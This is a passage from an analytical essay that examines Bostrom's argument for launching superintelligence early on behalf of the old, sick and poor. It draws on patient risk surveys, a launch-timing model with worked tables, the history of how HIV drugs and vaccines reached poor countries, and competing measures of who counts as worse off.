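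Findings elsewhere are also mixed. De Courson and colleagues report that in most comparisons within rich countries, people with lower incomes or less wealth take less risk. But among poor farmers in Madagascar, food insecurity was the best predictor of accepting hypothetical gambles. In a survey of Americans over 50, the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take risks, and people who depended heavily on social security became bolder shortly before their payments arrived. *A Review of Consequences of Poverty on Economic Decision-Making* describes another study that found no such difference among poor people before and after payday.

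Poor people may be cautious for several reasons. The review mentions the argument that people who are short of cash choose guaranteed money because they need it immediately, whatever their underlying attitude to risk. The economists Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr suggested in 2014 that poverty also causes stress, which can make people more averse to risk. If so, poverty would cause some of poor people's caution, which might disappear if they had more money.

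Laboratory games give the desperation account more support, though the stakes are low. In the four experiments in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, participants were more likely to steal from others when their own points fell below a critical level. The experiments did not support the further prediction that desperate people would ignore the size of the punishment. If people below the critical level still care how bad a loss would be, they might risk money but not their lives.

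### The risks patients say they would accept

Medical surveys come closer to the choice in Bostrom's argument because researchers can ask patients directly what risk of death they would accept. *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV* (Murray, Kratka and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 200 HIV patients at two Boston hospitals. All but one were on medication, and people with well-controlled HIV can expect a near-normal lifespan. The median patient would accept a 10% risk of death for a cure. Eighteen per cent would accept no risk, and about a quarter would accept a risk of 50% or more.

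On average, the patients expected their health in five years to be 77.7 out of 100 if they stayed on medication and 89.1 if they were cured. With these ratings as quality weights, and assuming that a cure would not lengthen life, the threshold formula gives 1 − 77.7/89.1, or about 13%. This is close to the median answer, but patients who expected a larger improvement in health were no more willing to risk death.

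Disadvantage did not have a consistent effect either. Patients with a poorer quality of life accepted more risk in a simple comparison, but after Murray and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the difference could have been due to chance. Employed patients named a maximum risk about 15 percentage points higher than the others, and patients with more money to spare also accepted more risk. These results fit poorly with the idea that poor people are more willing to risk their lives. Many patients struggled with the questions, and 24 of the 179 who stated a maximum risk contradicted themselves.

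Similar patients looked much more cautious when asked a different question. Fridman, Eyal and colleagues (2024), in *Willingness to trade-off years of life for an HIV cure*, asked 296 people with well-controlled HIV how much time they would give up from the end of their lives to be cured. The median answer was 61 days, and 21% would give up none. For someone with 25 good years left, a 10% risk of immediate death shortens life by two and a half years on average, about 15 times as much as 61 days. The two samples had the same average age, about 52, so age is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

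Participants who described their quality of life before answering also offered to give up more time than those who described it afterwards. People with a poor quality of life were more willing than others to give up time only if they had described it first. Fridman and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Still, it suggests that sick people do not always have their own disadvantages in mind when they decide what to risk.

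Patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, also vary in how much risk they accept. *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (2007) concluded from choices between hypothetical treatments that patients would accept higher risks of serious side effects for a more effective drug. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease*, a similar experiment with 155 patients, participants would accept a rare risk of infection or cancer if the treatment raised their chance of remission by 14 percentage points. But 45% belonged to groups that mainly wanted to avoid side effects or a course of steroids.

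Patients do not clearly become bolder with age. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* examined choices about treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Younger patients with a university degree were more likely to accept extra risk for extra benefit, while older patients without one were more likely to choose the treatment with the lowest risk of death. Among patients willing to make trade-offs, two more years without a relapse justified up to an 8% risk of death from treatment, provided the treatment carried no risk of severe side effects requiring hospital care.

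Some seriously ill people favour risky options. The health economist Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues wrote in 2012 of a "value of hope", the extra worth that cancer patients may see in a treatment that offers a chance of long survival rather than a more certain but modest benefit. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71% of respondents with HIV said they would join hazardous research towards a cure if they had less than six months to live. So did 41% of those without HIV, who must have had reasons other than being cured, such as helping other people.

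In surveys, people may also overstate their willingness to take risks. *The Importance of Social Engagement in the Development of an HIV Cure*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which far more people said they would join cure research than did. Stated willingness was also lower in studies that described riskier procedures in more detail. A question about a future launch would be even more hypothetical, since nobody can describe the procedure or the life that would follow.

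### Stated preferences and self-interest

People may prefer an early or a late launch because they are mistaken about the odds or the benefits. Murray and colleagues found that about a third of the patients they surveyed thought a cure for HIV would greatly reduce their risk of a heart attack. The researchers considered such expectations partly misinformed, and thought that many patients also exaggerated the chance that their current drugs would stop working.

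People also misjudge how a change will make them feel. Fridman and colleagues describe two common errors. People focus on what would change and forget what would stay the same, and they overlook adaptation, the tendency for strong feelings to fade as people get used to new circumstances. The researchers tried to correct both errors, expecting patients to become less willing to give up time for a cure, but neither attempt had that effect. They conclude that the errors may be hard to correct, or that something else explains the desire for a cure.

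Adaptation can also make a sick person's present life better than outsiders suppose. In Tsevat and colleagues' study, relatives underestimated how much elderly patients valued their remaining time. Healthy people who assume that the old and sick would gladly risk their lives could easily make the same mistake. But people who have adapted to hardship may not realise how much better their lives could be.

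Concern for others can change when people want a launch, even if they aren't mistaken about the facts. Young people may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and old people may want a later one for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out across the population. He adds that people may hide what they want if they expect others to disapprove, and that some may want an early launch for profit or glory.

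None of the patient surveys or studies of poverty concerned AI, and they do not establish that worse-off people want superintelligence sooner. Their results are consistent with some ill or poor people wanting to hurry and a larger number being wary. A survey could test this by asking people to choose between launch dates with stated risks and recording their health and finances as well as their age. Questions about general enthusiasm for AI would not be enough, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want superintelligence to arrive late or never. If most worse-off people preferred a later date, Bostrom's claim about their interests could still be true, but it would be harder to defend an early launch as done on their behalf.

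## Why waiting costs the old and the sick more

If a launch were now or never and success gave people 1,400 years of life, a person with ten years left could accept a risk of death only about two percentage points higher than a person with 40 years left could. Their interests differ much more when the launch can wait. If a safer launch would be possible in ten years, the person with 40 years left will probably live to benefit from it, while the person with ten may well have died.

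### The best time to launch

Bostrom's timing model balances two rates. Safety researchers gradually lower the chance that a launch kills everyone, while people go on dying of other causes. If the launch takes place after t years, the number of years a person can expect to live is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the life they can expect before the launch. The rest is their chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the length of life that follows. The delay that makes the total as large as possible is

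t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best delay, in years.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105.
- m₀ and m₁ are, as before, the yearly chances of dying without a launch and after a successful one.

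If the expression in square brackets is one or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of failure, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. A person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of giving them the long life. Waiting therefore also loses them about two points, so they have little reason to prefer either date. For a person with ten years left, the loss is about eight points, so they should want the launch immediately.

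The table applies the formula to three invented people. Safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, and success gives each of them 1,400 years.

| Expected years left | Risk at which launching becomes better than waiting | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 0.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |

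A delay that benefits people with longer to live can harm the person closest to death. With a 50% risk, an immediate launch gives people with 10, 40 and 60 years left an average of about 700 years each. A delay of 9.4 years raises the average to about 910 for the person with 40 years left and 980 for the person with 60. But the person with ten years left has only a 39% chance of surviving the delay, so their average falls to about 450.

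Häggström points out that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching at once even when the risk is 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work achieves nothing, so waiting cannot help. If the risk fell by just a thousandth each year, Bostrom's average person, who has 40 years left, should wait about 17 years, while someone with ten years left should still launch immediately. The person with 40 years left could accept a 97% risk if the alternative were never launching, but might do better to wait until the risk falls to 19%, depending on how fast safety work is progressing.

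Bostrom finds that the longest delays come when safety work progresses fairly slowly, because rapid work is soon finished and very slow work isn't worth waiting for. The speed also affects how much people disagree about when to launch. If a 50% risk fell by half each year, the three people in the table would prefer delays of 2.0, 3.9 and 4.5 years. If it fell by only 1% a year, they would all prefer an immediate launch.

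### Why a hard life is different from a short one

Bostrom's model implies that the old and the sick have a much stronger reason to want an early launch than people whose lives are hard but likely to be long.

With the quality weights q₀ and q₁ from the now-or-never formula and a discount rate of ρ, launching at once is best if the present risk is no higher than

[(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)] × [1 − q₀(m₁ + ρ)/(q₁(m₀ + ρ))]

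The second bracket is the earlier now-or-never threshold with discounting added. A worse present life raises it, but never above one, so the first bracket is an upper limit on the risk at which an immediate launch can be best. That limit depends on mortality but not on quality of life, and being closer to death raises it.

In the next table, the discount rate is 3%, safety work again lowers the risk by 10% a year, and life after a launch is twice as good as an ordinary life now.

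| Present situation | Highest risk for immediate launch | Ceiling | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years left, ordinary quality | 25% | 34% | 6.7 years |
| 40 years left, half that quality | 30% | 34% | 5.0 years |
| 10 years left, ordinary quality | 49% | 55% | 3 months |

Halving a person's quality of life brings their preferred launch date forward by less than two years. Even if their present life were worth almost nothing, they should wait about 3.6 years, because misery does not reduce their chance of being alive for a safer launch. When life after a launch would be far better than life now, the preferred date depends mostly on the person's chance of reaching that better life.

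Quality of life affects the threshold mostly because of discounting. Waiting postpones the better life, which matters to someone who wants good years soon. Without discounting, and with 1,400 years to gain, the threshold for a person with 40 years left could rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, however bad their life was.

Poverty can shorten life as well as lower its quality. If the person with half the ordinary quality of life had 30 years left instead of 40, their threshold would be 33%, and they would prefer to wait about four years. A poor person in good health still has much less reason to hurry than a dying person who is otherwise comfortable.

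Bostrom also lists people with higher discount rates among those who should want an earlier launch, but this depends on how much better life would become. If quality of life stays the same, discounting makes distant years less valuable and lengthens the best delay. For an average person facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 5% discount rate increases the best delay from 9.4 years to 12.5. If life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

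### When the risk of dying rises with age

These figures assume that a person's yearly chance of dying stays the same until the launch, but it rises with age. A healthy middle-aged person with 40 years left has far less than a 2.5% chance of dying this year, and most of their risk of dying comes decades later.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that someone knew they would live for exactly ten more years, and that a launch at any time before then could restore their health. Waiting would not reduce their chance of surviving until the launch, as long as it came before the ten years were up. They should wait almost ten years, while the risk falls from 20% to about 7%, but the formula for a person with ten expected years left implies that they should not wait at all.

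In a more realistic version, the yearly chance of dying doubles every eight years, which roughly matches adult ageing. A person who starts with a chance of 1 in 600 then has about 40 years left, and one who starts at 4.8% has about ten. If the risk of a launch falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, their preferred delays are as follows.

| Expected years left | Mortality | If the risk today is 20% | If the risk today is 50% |
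|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Constant | None | 0.3 years |
| 10 | Rising | None | 3 years |
| 40 | Constant | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 40 | Rising | 14 years | 19 years |

The change makes the middle-aged person much more patient in both cases and the old person slightly more patient in one. With a 20% risk, the gap between their preferred dates grows from eight months to 14 years. Bostrom's simplification therefore understates how much more waiting harms the old, but it makes an early launch look better for everyone else than it probably is. A constant death rate may be reasonable for an illness that is equally likely to kill at any time.

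### A short pause once the technology exists

Safety progress is also unlikely to be steady. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. The first ends when developers could deploy the technology, and during the second they deliberately hold it back. In the first phase, researchers can study only earlier systems and general methods. Once the real system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

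In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

Even a dying person can benefit from a pause when progress is that fast. The table below shows each person's chance of surviving both the pause and the launch, assuming constant mortality, a 50% risk when the technology first becomes available, and the slower of the two rates of progress for the five-year period.

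| Expected years left | No pause | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% | 65% | 42% |
| 40 | 50% | 65% | 72% | 68% |

All three people are better off after a pause of about three and a half months, during which the risk falls to 35%. The person with two years left should oppose extending the pause by a year, although the others would gain. Nobody in the table should want it to last more than six years. So an old or sick person can reasonably want developers to reach the final stage quickly and then pause briefly.

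Bostrom's own results, which include discounting and a better life after launch, follow a similar pattern. When the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Many of his other answers are 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where he assumes safety progress slows down. The exact lengths are therefore a poor guide to how long a real pause should be. The case for a short pause depends on rapid safety progress once the system exists, and nobody has yet been able to confirm that this would happen.

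He also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. In one scenario, the technology would ordinarily arrive in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to obtain the technology immediately and launch it after a 1.3-year pause, 3.7 years before it would ordinarily have arrived. If the initial risk is 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the ordinary arrival date. The calculation assumes that hurrying loses only the safety work that would have happened in the time saved. If competition or haste also made the system more dangerous, there would be less reason to speed up.

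A brief pause may be easier to arrange than a long one. Bostrom suggests that a developer in the lead could use some of its advantage to take extra precautions, and that the pause would end when a competitor caught up. He says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

A pause with no such limit could go on indefinitely. Bostrom observes that those in charge might always be people who are neither very old nor very sick and who would gain from waiting for decades. After those decades, others with their own reasons for delay might have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over how long to wait. Each postponement would then harm the people who are too old or too sick to wait.

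### When nobody knows the risk

The formula takes the present risk as known. Bostrom relaxes this by supposing that the risk when the technology first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the probability of failing the test equals the risk at that point. After each result, the decision-maker revises their estimate and either launches or keeps waiting.

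The best launch date depends on how the system performs in testing. A safe system will usually pass and can launch early, while repeated failures justify a longer delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch, although the average risk at launch rises slightly. The tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

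Information is worth less to people who are less likely to live to use it. Assuming a constant death rate, the extra 1.9 years of testing in the first of these scenarios would give a person with a life expectancy of 40 more years about a 5% chance of dying before the launch. For a person with a life expectancy of ten more years, the chance would be about 18%, far more than the three-point fall in risk could make up for.

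Safety work might also leave some risk that waiting cannot remove. Suppose a person with 40 years left to live faces a 50% risk. Half of that risk is permanent, and the other half falls by 10% a year. The basic formula, adjusted for this, gives a best delay of 5.6 years instead of 9.4. The permanent risk makes launching less valuable at any date, but it also shortens the best delay because each year of waiting removes less risk.

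### Medical progress without superintelligence

Better medicine would make waiting less harmful by keeping more people alive until a safer launch. Curing the sick by ordinary means would therefore remove much of their reason to hurry. In the basic model, if the risk today were 50%, a treatment that raised a person's remaining life expectancy from 10 years to 40 would lengthen their preferred delay from 0.3 years to 9.4. Raising their remaining life expectancy to 100 years would lengthen the delay to 17.3 years.

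People can change their plans before the treatment arrives. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years. People would face five years of mortality at the present level, then 45 years at about a tenth of it, which adds up to less than ten years of present risk.

He also considers a case in which mortality suddenly falls, when the technology becomes available, to the level he expects after a successful launch. If the technology is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year until then, the pause for an initial risk of 50% lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.1. Discounting limits the effect, since people who care less about the future have reason to want the better life sooner even if they are in no danger of dying. When the technology already exists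 and the risk is 80%, the pause grows from 6.3 years to 18 with a discount rate of 3%, and to nearly 34 with a rate of 1.5%.

Bostrom thinks any abrupt change in mortality at that stage is more likely to be for the worse. Less advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, whereas new medicines take time to go through clinical trials and reach large numbers of patients. If mortality doubled instead of falling, the best pause in the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80% would drop from 3 years to 1.3.

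Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely major life extension is without superintelligence. He says that effective anti-ageing treatments could make the best launch date considerably later, and that they are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. But his main tables keep mortality constant until launch, which in effect assumes that no such treatment will arrive first. A serious estimate would have to include medical advances from narrower AI systems, which Bostrom accepts might produce a breakthrough.

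This omission affects the young more than the dying. Assuming a constant risk of death, if an anti-ageing treatment were 20 years away, a person with 60 expected years left would have a 72% chance of living to receive it, compared with 61% for a person with 40 expected years left and 14% for a person with ten. Allowing for such a treatment would give younger people another reason to wait, but would give little extra reason to someone likely to die before it arrives.

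## Whether the gains would reach the people who are worst off

The worst off would share the risk of a launch that could kill everyone, whether or not they would receive the treatments that a successful launch makes possible. Living to see a success would be of little use to them without those treatments, so the case for launching early on their behalf depends on their receiving them.

Bostrom sets aside most questions about who benefits, although he grants that the answers may be "correlated in various ways to when" superintelligence is launched. He assumes that a successful launch would benefit everyone at once, but he expects medicines from less advanced AI to spread slowly. These assumptions are consistent only if superintelligence would also remove most of the obstacles to distributing medicine.

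### Adding a chance of access

The now-or-never threshold is easy to adjust for uncertain access. Let L₀ be the years a person has left without the benefits of a launch, L₁ the years they would have with them, and a the chance that a successful launch brings them those benefits. If people who miss out simply go on living as before, the acceptable-risk threshold is

1 − L₀/(a × L₁ + (1 − a) × L₀)

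Suppose a poor person has 30 years left, a rich person has 40, and the rich person is certain of access.

| Person and chance of access | Threshold if success gives 60 years | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, certain | 33% | 97.1% |
| Poor, certain | 50% | 97.9% |
| Poor, 1 in 2 | 33% | 95.8% |
| Poor, 1 in 10 | 9% | 82% |
| Poor, 1 in 100 | 1% | 31% |

The poor person can accept more risk than the rich one only if their chance of access is better than even for the 60-year prize, or about three in four for the 1,400-year prize. But even a one-in-ten chance at 1,400 years is worth a great deal, so someone who expects the larger prize could accept a high risk even if they will probably be left out.

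Access also affects when a person would prefer the technology to be launched. Suppose a launch today has a 50% risk of killing everyone and safety work lowers that risk by a tenth each year. With 60 years of life to gain and certain access, the timing formula gives a best delay of about 14 years for the poor person and 20 for the rich one. If the poor person has only a one-in-ten chance of access, their best delay rises to about 30 years. With 1,400 years to gain, the same fall in access lengthens their best delay only from 7.2 years to 8.8, which is still slightly shorter than the rich person's 9.4. Poor access therefore makes the poor person prefer a later launch than the rich person when the gain is modest, but a very large gain can keep their preferred launch earlier unless access is extremely unlikely.

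The formula can overstate the benefit to poor people, because a launch that succeeds for others could leave those without access worse off than before. If missing out would reduce a poor person's remaining years from 30 to 25, a one-in-ten chance of 60 years would give them an average of 28.5 years. They should then oppose the launch even if it carried no risk of killing anyone.

### How long medicines took to reach poor countries

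The history of HIV treatment gives some idea of how long a poor person might have to wait. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them, roughly 7% of those who needed treatment under the guidelines of the time. Treatment did not reach half of all people with HIV worldwide until 2016, and millions died in the meantime. Coverage is now over 75% worldwide and over 80% in eastern and southern Africa, the region with the most cases.

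The hepatitis B vaccine spread even more slowly at first. The United States licensed it in 1981, but only about 1% of the world's infants received the full three doses in 1990, and about 30% in 2000. Coverage is now above 80%. Babies also need a dose within a day of birth to protect them from infection by their mothers, but in Africa fewer than one in five receive it on time.

COVID-19 vaccines reached poor countries much sooner, though still late for an emergency. Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020. A year later, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. By the end of 2023, the share in low-income countries had risen to only about a third, and a first dose helped less by then because most people had already caught the virus.

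HIV treatment and routine hepatitis B vaccination eventually reached most of the people who needed them, so these cases do not support a permanently low chance of access. They do suggest a delay of years or decades, which matters most to people closest to death. The old and sick people who have the strongest reason to want an early launch could die before its benefits reach them, even if it succeeds.

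### AI and the gap between countries

Recent assessments of AI mostly measure income and AI use, so they are only indirect evidence about who would receive life-extending medicine. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gaps between countries if governments fail to manage it. For much of the past 50 years, many lower-income countries had been catching up in health, education and income. *The Next Great Divergence*, the UNDP report behind the warning, found that two in three people in some high-income economies use AI, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries.

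AI is nevertheless spreading unusually fast. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40, and computers and the internet about 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But in April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. These percentages exclude people with no internet connection, so the gap across whole populations was wider.

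Access to a tool does not guarantee that it will work well. The World Bank describes a medical AI system in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. A superintelligence might correct such mistakes easily, but a clinic without power or medicines would still need someone to supply them before it could treat patients.

*The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates how far AI might make countries' incomes diverge. Its estimates depend on how many of a country's jobs AI could affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can obtain the necessary technology. In the high-growth scenario, AI raises world output by nearly 4% over ten years and US output by 5.6%. Advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If access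 to the technology is limited, the effect on US growth is more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the gap but does not close it. A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, also concludes that advanced economies will probably gain more in the short term.

Gains of a few per cent are much smaller than those Bostrom imagines. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop that considered a scenario closer to his. In December 2025, about 50 participants discussed AI that could do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. They expected low-income countries to gain, but advanced economies to take a disproportionate share whether the technology spread slowly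 or quickly. These were informed opinions about what would happen under existing policies, so different policies could change the outcome.

A widening gap does not by itself defeat the argument for an early launch. The poor person in the worked example needs a good chance of living longer, and their threshold doesn't change if a rich person gains even more. The greater worry is that some people could be made worse off. Participants at the workshop thought that cheap robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries, cutting off a route by which poorer countries have developed. Barhoumi and colleagues also mention money flowing out of countries that are poorly prepared for AI. If those losses made food or medical care harder to afford, people without access to the new medicine could die sooner than they would have before.

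National averages also hide people who are badly off in rich countries. Cerutti and colleagues did not model inequality within countries, so their results cannot show whether an uninsured patient in the United States would share in the economy's gains.

### Cheap abundance and late access

Supporters of an early launch can reply that past medicines were scarce and expensive, while superintelligence could make almost everything cheap. If treating another person cost almost nothing, even a slightly generous government or company could afford to treat everyone. HIV drugs give this reply some support, since the price of a year's treatment was more than $10,000 in 2000 and later fell below $100 in poor countries. But the price fell because generic manufacturers competed and campaigners put pressure on drug companies, and foreign donors still paid for much of the treatment.

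A low price may not be enough. The hepatitis B birth dose costs less than a dollar, yet most African newborns do not receive it on time. Many are born at home, far from a health worker with a refrigerated supply. Superintelligence might solve this problem too, by providing machines to deliver and inject the vaccine, but whoever controlled those machines would still have to be willing to send them.

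Nobody can be sure that the rich would be willing to share the gains. The World Bank notes that a small number of companies in a few economies already control the most advanced AI models and the chips and data centres that run them. If machines could do nearly all work, poor people would also lose the bargaining power that comes from other people needing their labour. But the rich would have less to gain from exploiting them, and sharing would require much less sacrifice than it does now. Whether abundance would make access likely depends on politics as much as on technology.

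The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) forecasts that ordinary AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments act quickly to improve electricity supplies, internet connections, skills and institutions.

Another reply is that late access is better than none. A delay acts like a lower chance of access in the threshold formula, because the person benefits only if they survive until the treatment arrives. The table applies the World Bank's historical delays to the poor person with 30 years left, assuming that mortality is constant and that treatment gives 60 more years from the date it arrives.

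| Delay after a successful launch | Chance of surviving the delay | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 20 years, as for computers and the internet | 51% | 34% |
| 40 years, as for electricity | 26% | 21% |
| 80 years, as for steam engines | 7% | 6% |

If the treatment reaches the poor person 40 years late, they still have a reason to accept a risk of up to 21% when the alternative is never launching. But if the delay is about 21 years or more, they can accept no more risk than the rich person who gets the treatment immediately. The reply therefore shows that a launch could still benefit poor people, but it doesn't show that they should be in more of a hurry than everyone else.

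The terms of access can matter more than the launch date. Suppose the risk of a launch is 20%. With a one-in-ten chance of access, the poor person can expect 26.4 years from launching, fewer than the 30 they can expect without it. With a one-in-two chance, they can expect 36. An enforceable promise to share the benefits could make the gamble worthwhile for them without making the technology safer. Governments could negotiate such a promise while developers were still building the system, so it would not necessarily delay the launch. If it did, the delay might benefit a poor 20-year-old but harm a dying person.

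### Relieving deprivation without a launch

A different objection is that poor people should not have to gamble with their lives to escape conditions that others could relieve now. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. Money, clean water and basic health care would save many of them without risking human extinction.

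Such help would also weaken the case for hurrying, as better medicine would for the sick. If it raised the poor person's remaining life expectancy from 30 years to 40, the highest risk they would accept for the 60-year prize would fall from 50% to 33%, even if they were certain to get access. They would then want the same launch date as the rich person.

Existing AI could provide some of this help. The World Bank argues that most developing countries can benefit by adopting and adapting existing systems. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecasting system saved some small farmers up to $560 each. AI can also let less specialised health workers screen medical images where specialists are scarce. The evidence in medicine is still thin, since only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

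A supporter of an early launch could answer that the help may never come. Rich countries have been able to relieve much of the world's poverty for decades and have not done so. If they keep refusing, a poor person's alternative to a launch is continued poverty, and the threshold should reflect the life they will actually have. This is a fair answer to the question of what that person has reason to want, but a much weaker justification from a government or company that could help them in other ways. That government or company would be citing poverty it had chosen not to relieve as a reason to risk their lives. Whether the poor person's consent would be valid is a separate question.

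The answer is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the gains will reach everyone. Someone who expects the rich to go on withholding cheap medicine has some reason to expect them to withhold life extension too. Expecting them to withhold medicine now but share the gains later is consistent only if sharing will become so much easier after a launch that they become willing to do it. Extreme abundance might have that effect, but the whole case for hurrying on behalf of the poor would then depend on its doing so.

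The objection that safer remedies exist is weaker for old age and incurable illness than for poverty and treatable disease. Redistribution cannot cure advanced dementia or stop ageing, and a rich 85-year-old already has the best available care. People whom no existing treatment can save also lose the most by waiting, and their realistic alternatives to a launch are medical research that may come too late and care that makes their remaining time more comfortable.

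## Who counts as worse off when lives differ in length

A rich 85-year-old with heart disease loses more by waiting than almost anyone else, but that does not make her badly off. She has few years left, but she has already lived longer than most people will. The fourth premise gives extra weight to the worse off, so its effect on the launch date depends on whether people like her count as worse off.

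### Four measures

Bostrom distinguishes four ways that length of life might make someone better or worse off. The first counts the years a person has left, the second the years they have lived, and the third the total. On the fourth, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little.

Old people generally want an earlier launch than young people do. A measure that counts old people as worse off therefore makes the launch date earlier, and one that counts young people as worse off makes it later.

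| Measure | Who is worse off | Effect of priority on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total years | People who will die young; in rich countries, on Bostrom's estimate, the old more than the young | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Full cup | The young, who may not reach seventy | Much later |

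These effects can be outweighed. Bostrom notes that even if the young count as worse off for having lived less, other badly-off people may still have reason to want an early launch. He also sees a slight offsetting effect when the old get priority. Old people care about others who are mostly younger than they are, so giving extra weight to their concerns also gives some to the young.

### The single dose and a case against it

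To test the measures, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let the recipient live to 50. If we measure by years already lived, the 10-year-old is worse off and has the stronger claim to the dose. Bostrom finds that implausible. He thinks the two claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's may be stronger.

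The case counts against years already lived, but it does not separate the other measures as clearly. The patients have equal claims by total years, since both would otherwise die at 30, and by the full cup, since both would die forty years short of seventy. Only years remaining favours the 20-year-old, and its appeal here may come partly from the fact that the 10-year-old has twenty years in which someone might make a second dose, while the 20-year-old has ten. Anyone certain that no second dose will ever exist has less reason to prefer the 20-year-old.

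A different case is evidence against using years remaining to judge who is worse off. Suppose a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old each have one year to live, and there is only one dose of a drug that would give either of them ten more healthy years. They have the same time left and would gain the same amount, so their claims are equal if we count only years remaining. Most people would probably give the dose to the 20-year-old, who will otherwise die at 21.

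| Measure | 10-year-old or 20-year-old, both dying at 30 | 20-year-old or 80-year-old, both with a year left |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | 20-year-old | Equal |
| Years already lived | 10-year-old | 20-year-old |
| Total years | Equal | 20-year-old |
| Full cup | Equal | 20-year-old |

Total years and the full cup fit the usual judgement in both cases. They differ over people past seventy. If one person will die at 72 and another at 95, the first is worse off by total years, but neither has missed much by the full cup.

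### Total years and medical progress

Judging who is worse off by total years of life supports an earlier launch only if the old can expect shorter whole lives than the young. This is not obvious, because anyone who has reached 80 has already survived the risks that kill others younger. Bostrom answers that the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. He suggests that if life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, expected total lifespan may be lowest for people now about 80 and higher for people younger or older than that.

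Official life tables make that low point doubtful. According to the United Nations' *Life expectancy at specified ages for each sex*, Canadians in 2021 could expect to live to about 82 at birth, 84 at age 50 and 90 at age 80, averaging the figures for men and women. These figures are based on death rates staying as they are. As a rough allowance for progress, suppose everyone gains one year for every ten they have left. The newborn would then reach about 90, the 50-year-old 87 and the 80-year-old 91. This gives a U-shape, but its low point is at about 50, and the 80-year-old is the best off of the three. Progress would have to add more than five years to every ten to move the low point to 80.

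The differences are also small, at most about four years in lives of around 90. Giving priority to people who live fewer years in total would therefore barely change the launch date in a rich country, at least if medicine improves gradually.

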